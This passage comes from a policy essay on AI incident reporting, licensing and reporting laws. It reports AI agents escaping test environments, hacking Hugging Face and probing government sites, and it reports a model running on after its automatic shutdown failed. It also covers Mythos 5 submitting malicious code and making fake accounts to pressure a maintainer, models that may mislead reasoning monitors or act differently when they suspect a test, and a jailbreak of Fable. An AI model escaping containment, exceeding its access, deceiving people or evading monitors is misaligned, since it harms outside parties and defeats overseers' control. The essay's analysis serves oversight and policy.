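Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, which would make them easier to track. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed about 60,000 people, and Western governments learned much of the detail only after one of them defected in 1989. A large staff is more likely to expose a secret at a company, where employees can resign and talk to reporters, than in a state that can imprison them.

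Even in a freer setting, people who know may not speak up. About sixty outsiders knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing, and none of them stopped him. The draft treaty's whistleblower programmes would at least give such people someone to tell, but potential informants will also notice how employers treat critics, such as the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

### Why detection is getting harder

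All of this depends on frontier training needing thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the factor at about six. The table shows how many H100 chips a 100-day run would need to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

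| Time from now | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 23,400 | 23,400 |
| Two years | 2,600 | 650 |
| Four years | 290 | 18 |

In the right-hand column, a project that once needed a small power station would need little more than the 16 chips that the draft treaty lets people own without monitoring. To prevent this, the draft bans research into better methods. A halt would also slow such research by limiting experiments. The table is about matching today's models, whereas the treaty's main purpose is to prevent much more capable ones.

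In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best in the world at the time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of the size of its training runs had typically been too high, even though the company operates openly, which suggests that a secret run would be hard to detect from a distance. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a hidden group with few chips would struggle to find the next improvement itself.

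Using a finished model is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about thirteenfold a year. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Lower running costs matter because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

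They could not do that for a model whose weights are already public. By December 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, were some months behind the frontier. The draft treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Even dangerous material that officials try to control can go missing for decades, as the smallpox vials at NIH did, and a file is easier to copy and keep than a virus, which has to be grown and kept cold.

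### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered this only days later, according to the nonprofits that sued in November. It then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted the jobs one at a time.

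For two weeks, OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a second reason for the pause, which was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. No regulator had ordered the company to stop. A report of 10 August, posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, mentioned a halt to some "internal activities", and OpenAI explained the pause publicly on 18 August. By then it had resumed part of the work, though its largest planned training run was still on hold.

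The company wrote that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. Under its new rules, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an urgent alert was false.

The rules failed their first well-documented test. On 20 September a research model got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

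OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it decided this on 25 September, hours after disclosing other incidents. OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October, so the public would have heard about it five days after it began. On 28 September it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned a new one. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

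The closest historical match is the six-month halt to American nuclear tests after the Baneberry leak of 1970. The tests leaked far less once they resumed. OpenAI stopped for days or weeks, and nobody has comparably measured whether its containment now works. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reported that its own testing agents had escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. OpenAI would not have published that if it wanted to hide its near misses.

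OpenAI had little chance of hiding the Hugging Face attack, since the victim was another company. The accident affected outsiders, as did the Soviet explosion at Chagan in 1965, whose debris crossed the border. But outsiders don't always notice. An OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September. If OpenAI itself noticed late, the delay came from slow detection rather than concealment. A secret laboratory whose agent did the same thing would have had good reason never to tell the Australians.

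Unlike in any of the historical cases, detecting an AI accident can depend on the model's own account of what it is doing. Some of OpenAI's monitoring reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, which may not reflect what the model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, told reporters that it had designed training to reduce the chance that models learn to mislead the monitors, according to Fortune (2026). A company that is willing to report its accidents may therefore still not know about some of them.

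Disclosing accidents has exposed AI companies to investigation and litigation. The Senate opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which began the November lawsuit, opens with a list of escapes and break-ins, several of which the companies had disclosed themselves. It also quotes executives' warnings and a risk that Anthropic described to investors, and uses all of this to argue that the companies must stop. If the court agrees, other developers could conclude that disclosing accidents leads to a shutdown, as American virologists could have done after 2014. OpenAI's own pauses were far less threatening because it could resume as soon as it judged that it had fixed the problem, whereas NIH kept harmless tuberculosis projects on hold for more than a year.

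Staying quiet can also make a company look better than a rival that speaks up. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Weeks later, TechSpot reported the break-ins by Anthropic's agents as well.

None of this shows how a company would behave under a legal ban. OpenAI was doing lawful work when it disclosed these incidents, and senators and outside researchers were already looking for others. Under the draft treaty, reporting the September escape would also have meant admitting to unauthorised training.

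### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had themselves told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

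As with the laboratory accidents of 2014, people told the government about a problem and the government responded by trying to stop research. The penalty for reporting was much smaller this time, because the NSA only asked the companies to stop and they could apparently refuse. They were also reporting a discovery, not an accident. Still, a company that expects to be asked to stop after each report has a reason to delay the next one.

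Keeping a weakness in a code secret can do some good, because publishing it before anyone has a replacement helps thieves and spies. Secrecy could not help the patients at Sverdlovsk, whose doctors needed to know at once that they were treating anthrax. But it is hard to make sure that the people who must replace the code find out in time. Telling an intelligence agency doesn't ensure this. American intelligence had reports of the Kyshtym nuclear accident for decades and did not publish them.

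That month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The displacement argument is stronger here than for frontier training, because someone looking for a weakness only has to use a capable model, not build one. If two American companies stopped looking, they would find fewer weaknesses to warn people about, while anyone else with a good enough model could keep looking.

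## AI licensing and the duty to report incidents

Licensing would let AI companies keep training and selling powerful models under a regulator's conditions. Congress has not created such a system, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Some policy analysts regard this as licensing in practice. California and the European Union already require some developers to report serious incidents.

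### How a licence would differ from a ban

A government could license the training of a model, its release, or both. To get a training licence, a developer might have to describe the planned run, show that the weights would be hard to steal, and agree to stop if the model reached certain abilities. A release licence might depend on test results, including some from outside evaluators. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed something like a release licence in June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his view that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require something close to a training licence for medium-sized runs.

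Suppose an AI agent escapes from its test environment at a licensed company. An engineer who reports the escape admits only to an accident in permitted work, so R, the penalty for reporting, is smaller than under a ban. The company could lose its licence for hiding the escape, so C, the penalty for concealment, is large. If inspectors had a right to read the company's logs, q, the chance of discovery, would also rise. Canada's licensed laboratories report dozens of incidents a year under roughly these conditions.

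A licence does less to encourage reporting when a company has broken its terms. If the escaped model was larger than the regulator had approved, reporting the escape would expose the violation, just as reporting an accident would at a laboratory doing banned research. A regulator can also respond to an honest report by suspending the licence. For a company that earns most of its money from one or two models, a suspension could cost far more than a fine.

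### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and security. It gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An article in Just Security pointed out that agencies could not lawfully have created one anyway without statutory authority.

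A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reportedly took the finding to Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Nolan (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with senior officials.

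On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models by name.

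The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the weakness could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It later found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

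The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) and to give officials more early access to new models. If Anthropic keeps these promises, the withdrawal will have brought the government more information.

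But it may also discourage people from looking for weaknesses or writing them down. The R Street Institute, a think tank, asked whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI companies "every time a vulnerability surfaces". Amazon's researchers reported a weakness in another company's product, and Anthropic suffered most of the consequences. Anthropic's engineers now know that their newest model could be off the market for weeks if they find another weakness. The risk is smaller if Sacks is right, because a company could have kept its model on sale by fixing the problem at once.

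### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, called the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had made the same case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It prepared a wide release only after officials approved one in July. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

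The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the arrangement the "worst version" of licensing because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), however, says the order stops short of formal licensing and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. Two cases are weak evidence of a system, but other developers have almost certainly noticed them.

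The arrangement has no published conditions to help a company decide whether to report. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. The White House chose not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy seeking information about it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release any. Keeping the framework secret removes the certainty that makes confessing attractive to risk-averse people in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

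### Three reporting laws

The laws in California, New York and the European Union differ most in their deadlines and fines. The European column covers only the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
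| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

**California.** The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

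- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only the rule on deception clearly covers near misses, and it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit.

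Many incidents from 2026 would be hard to fit into this list. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents caused no known injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had also deceived the company in the way the law describes. The escape that September comes closer to fitting because the model got around its internet restrictions, but lawyers could argue over whether it used deception. OpenAI disclosed both incidents anyway.

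The law also covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. According to Jared Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer. If he included all the training that the law counts, California encourages but does not require Anthropic to report incidents involving those models. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

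The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law than the original bill was, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IRMI, an insurance publisher, explains that a report must contain the same four items as in California: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the original bill had much higher fines, of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also notes that a White House order sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits, so neither state's rules are secure.

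The European Union has two channels for reporting AI incidents, as Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, generally report to national authorities. This second duty took effect in August 2026, but most other requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

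The European definition of a serious incident includes death, violations of fundamental rights, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the voluntary code, developers of general-purpose models have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a model copying out its own weights. This is closer than California's list to the incidents that happened in 2026.

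California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and European officials must protect confidential business information. The California Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymous totals. Its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027, so there are no official figures yet on how often developers report. None of the three laws promises leniency to a company that reports its own incidents, although European national authorities must consider self-reporting when setting some fines for high-risk systems.

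### The price of silence in California

California's fines apply to large frontier developers, which are those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Even the smallest takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum fine for failing to report an incident. Suppose such a company has a one-in-four chance of being found out if it stays silent. The table compares its expected fine with what it might lose by reporting, assuming for simplicity that one model brings in all its revenue.

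| Result of reporting | R ($ million) | q × C ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some work for lawyers and engineers | 0.1 | 0.25 | Report |
| One day's withdrawal of the model | 1.4 | 0.25 | Hide |
| An 18-day withdrawal, like Anthropic's | 25 | 0.25 | Hide |

If the company expects a report to take its model off the market for even one day, the fine for failing to report is too small to make reporting the less expensive choice, even if the incident were certain to be discovered. California's law gives the state no power to withdraw a model, but officials may pass reports to the federal government, which has already forced one company to withdraw a model.

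C includes more than the fine for not reporting. A company that hides an incident might also make a false public statement and break its own published safety framework, and each of these can bring a separate fine. It would risk lawsuits and the loss of customers and staff. These other consequences probably discourage concealment more than the fine for not reporting does. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for those that fail to do so.

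For a large company, the European maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days' revenue. If a hidden incident has a one-in-four chance of discovery, the expected fine is nearly three days' revenue, which is a much stronger reason to report. But the same maximum applies to a developer that failed to control the risk behind the incident. If the report reveals such a failure, R could be as large as C.

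### What developers and testers have disclosed

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and said it caused no harm.

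The institute also replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know whether they would behave as well outside one. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

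These replays could help other developers far more than the short description California asks for. But the institute and Anthropic had little reason to hide the incident, since the testing was lawful and an outsider had already received the malicious code. California's law would not have required either of them to report it, because the institute is not a developer and the model deceived the maintainer rather than Anthropic.

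After disclosing its own agents' three break-ins on 30 July, Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

A dispute at OpenAI also involved communication with METR. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

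In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public evidence does not show which account is more accurate, and nobody has measured the effect on other staff. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who are unsure what is allowed may say less to outside evaluators.

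California's whistleblower rules would not remove this doubt. They protect certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or people with the relevant authority inside the company. The rules do not list outside evaluators such as METR among these recipients.

### How to make reporting safer

A reporting system could treat near misses more leniently than serious accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, proposes mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for other reports. The database would be modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system and run from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

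AI incident reports would be harder to anonymize than aviation reports. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so readers could often guess who had filed a report. Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, found that a useful report on an attack against an AI agent may need to include the agent's memory, permissions and use of tools. These details could expose private data and trade secrets, and attackers might target the database. A legal limit on how the government may use a report would therefore protect companies better than removing their names.

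It also matters who receives the reports. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, so developers may not trust NIST with reports of near misses. In New York, the Department of Financial Services will both receive reports and enforce parts of the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The European Commission also does both. California separates the two roles better, since its emergency office receives reports and its attorney general brings cases. But nothing in the law stops the attorney general from using a report as evidence.

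Congress could assign the collection of incident reports to a body with no power to punish, as in aviation. That body would still need to warn potential victims quickly, because an escaped agent may keep attacking computers after its developer files a report.

Lawmakers could also raise the penalty for concealment above the penalty for the incident itself. If a company fears that reporting will lead to an 18-day withdrawal and sees a one-in-four chance of discovery, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 72 days' revenue, which is about a fifth of its yearly total and more than six times the European maximum. Reducing the loss from reporting would be easier. If the government promised that a prompt report would lead to a withdrawal of no more than two days, any concealment penalty above eight days' revenue would be enough, and the European maximum already exceeds that. The promise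 would need an exception for a model that was still dangerous after two days.

Better protection for insiders and outside researchers would raise q. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators a safe harbour. California's law included the whistleblower protection but not the safe harbour. It could add approved evaluators to the list of people whom employees may safely tell. Inspectors also need records to check. The European rules for high-risk systems require companies to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a slow attack on an agent may go unnoticed for longer.

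Governments also need to share incident reports with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help one government warn the other before an escaped agent did more damage. But the two sides in the nuclear test ban told each other about leaks without telling their own citizens, so governments should also have to tell the people whose systems are affected.

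### Objections to immunity and licensing

Immunity could protect a negligent company, which might save money on containment, report each escape and avoid punishment every time. Excluding recklessness and repeated failures would help, but it would leave some doubt about who is protected. The government could promise not to fine a company based on its own report while leaving victims free to sue. That would be fairer to a company like Hugging Face, but companies would still fear lawsuits like the one the nonprofits filed in November.

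Licensing could also favour the largest companies. Anthropic has promised staff and computing power for government testing, and a small rival could not easily do the same. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Developers could use such a scale to predict the response to a report, but the companies writing it would have an incentive to favour themselves. Exempting small developers would reduce their costs but leave their accidents unreported.

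A licence gives officials power over companies they dislike. The James Madison Institute argues that any regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power". The Center for American Progress, which supports new legislation, warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. It wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction. Those safeguards would also encourage reporting, because a company that could challenge the unfair withdrawal of its licence would have less to fear from admitting an accident.

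Finally, a regulator could not threaten unlicensed developers with the loss of a licence, and many of them would be beyond its reach. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House framework leaves out open models and was not designed for Chinese laboratories. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. If an agent built on a downloaded model escapes, the original developer may never hear about it. A reporting duty for companies that rent out computing power could catch some of these incidents, but not those on a user's own machines.
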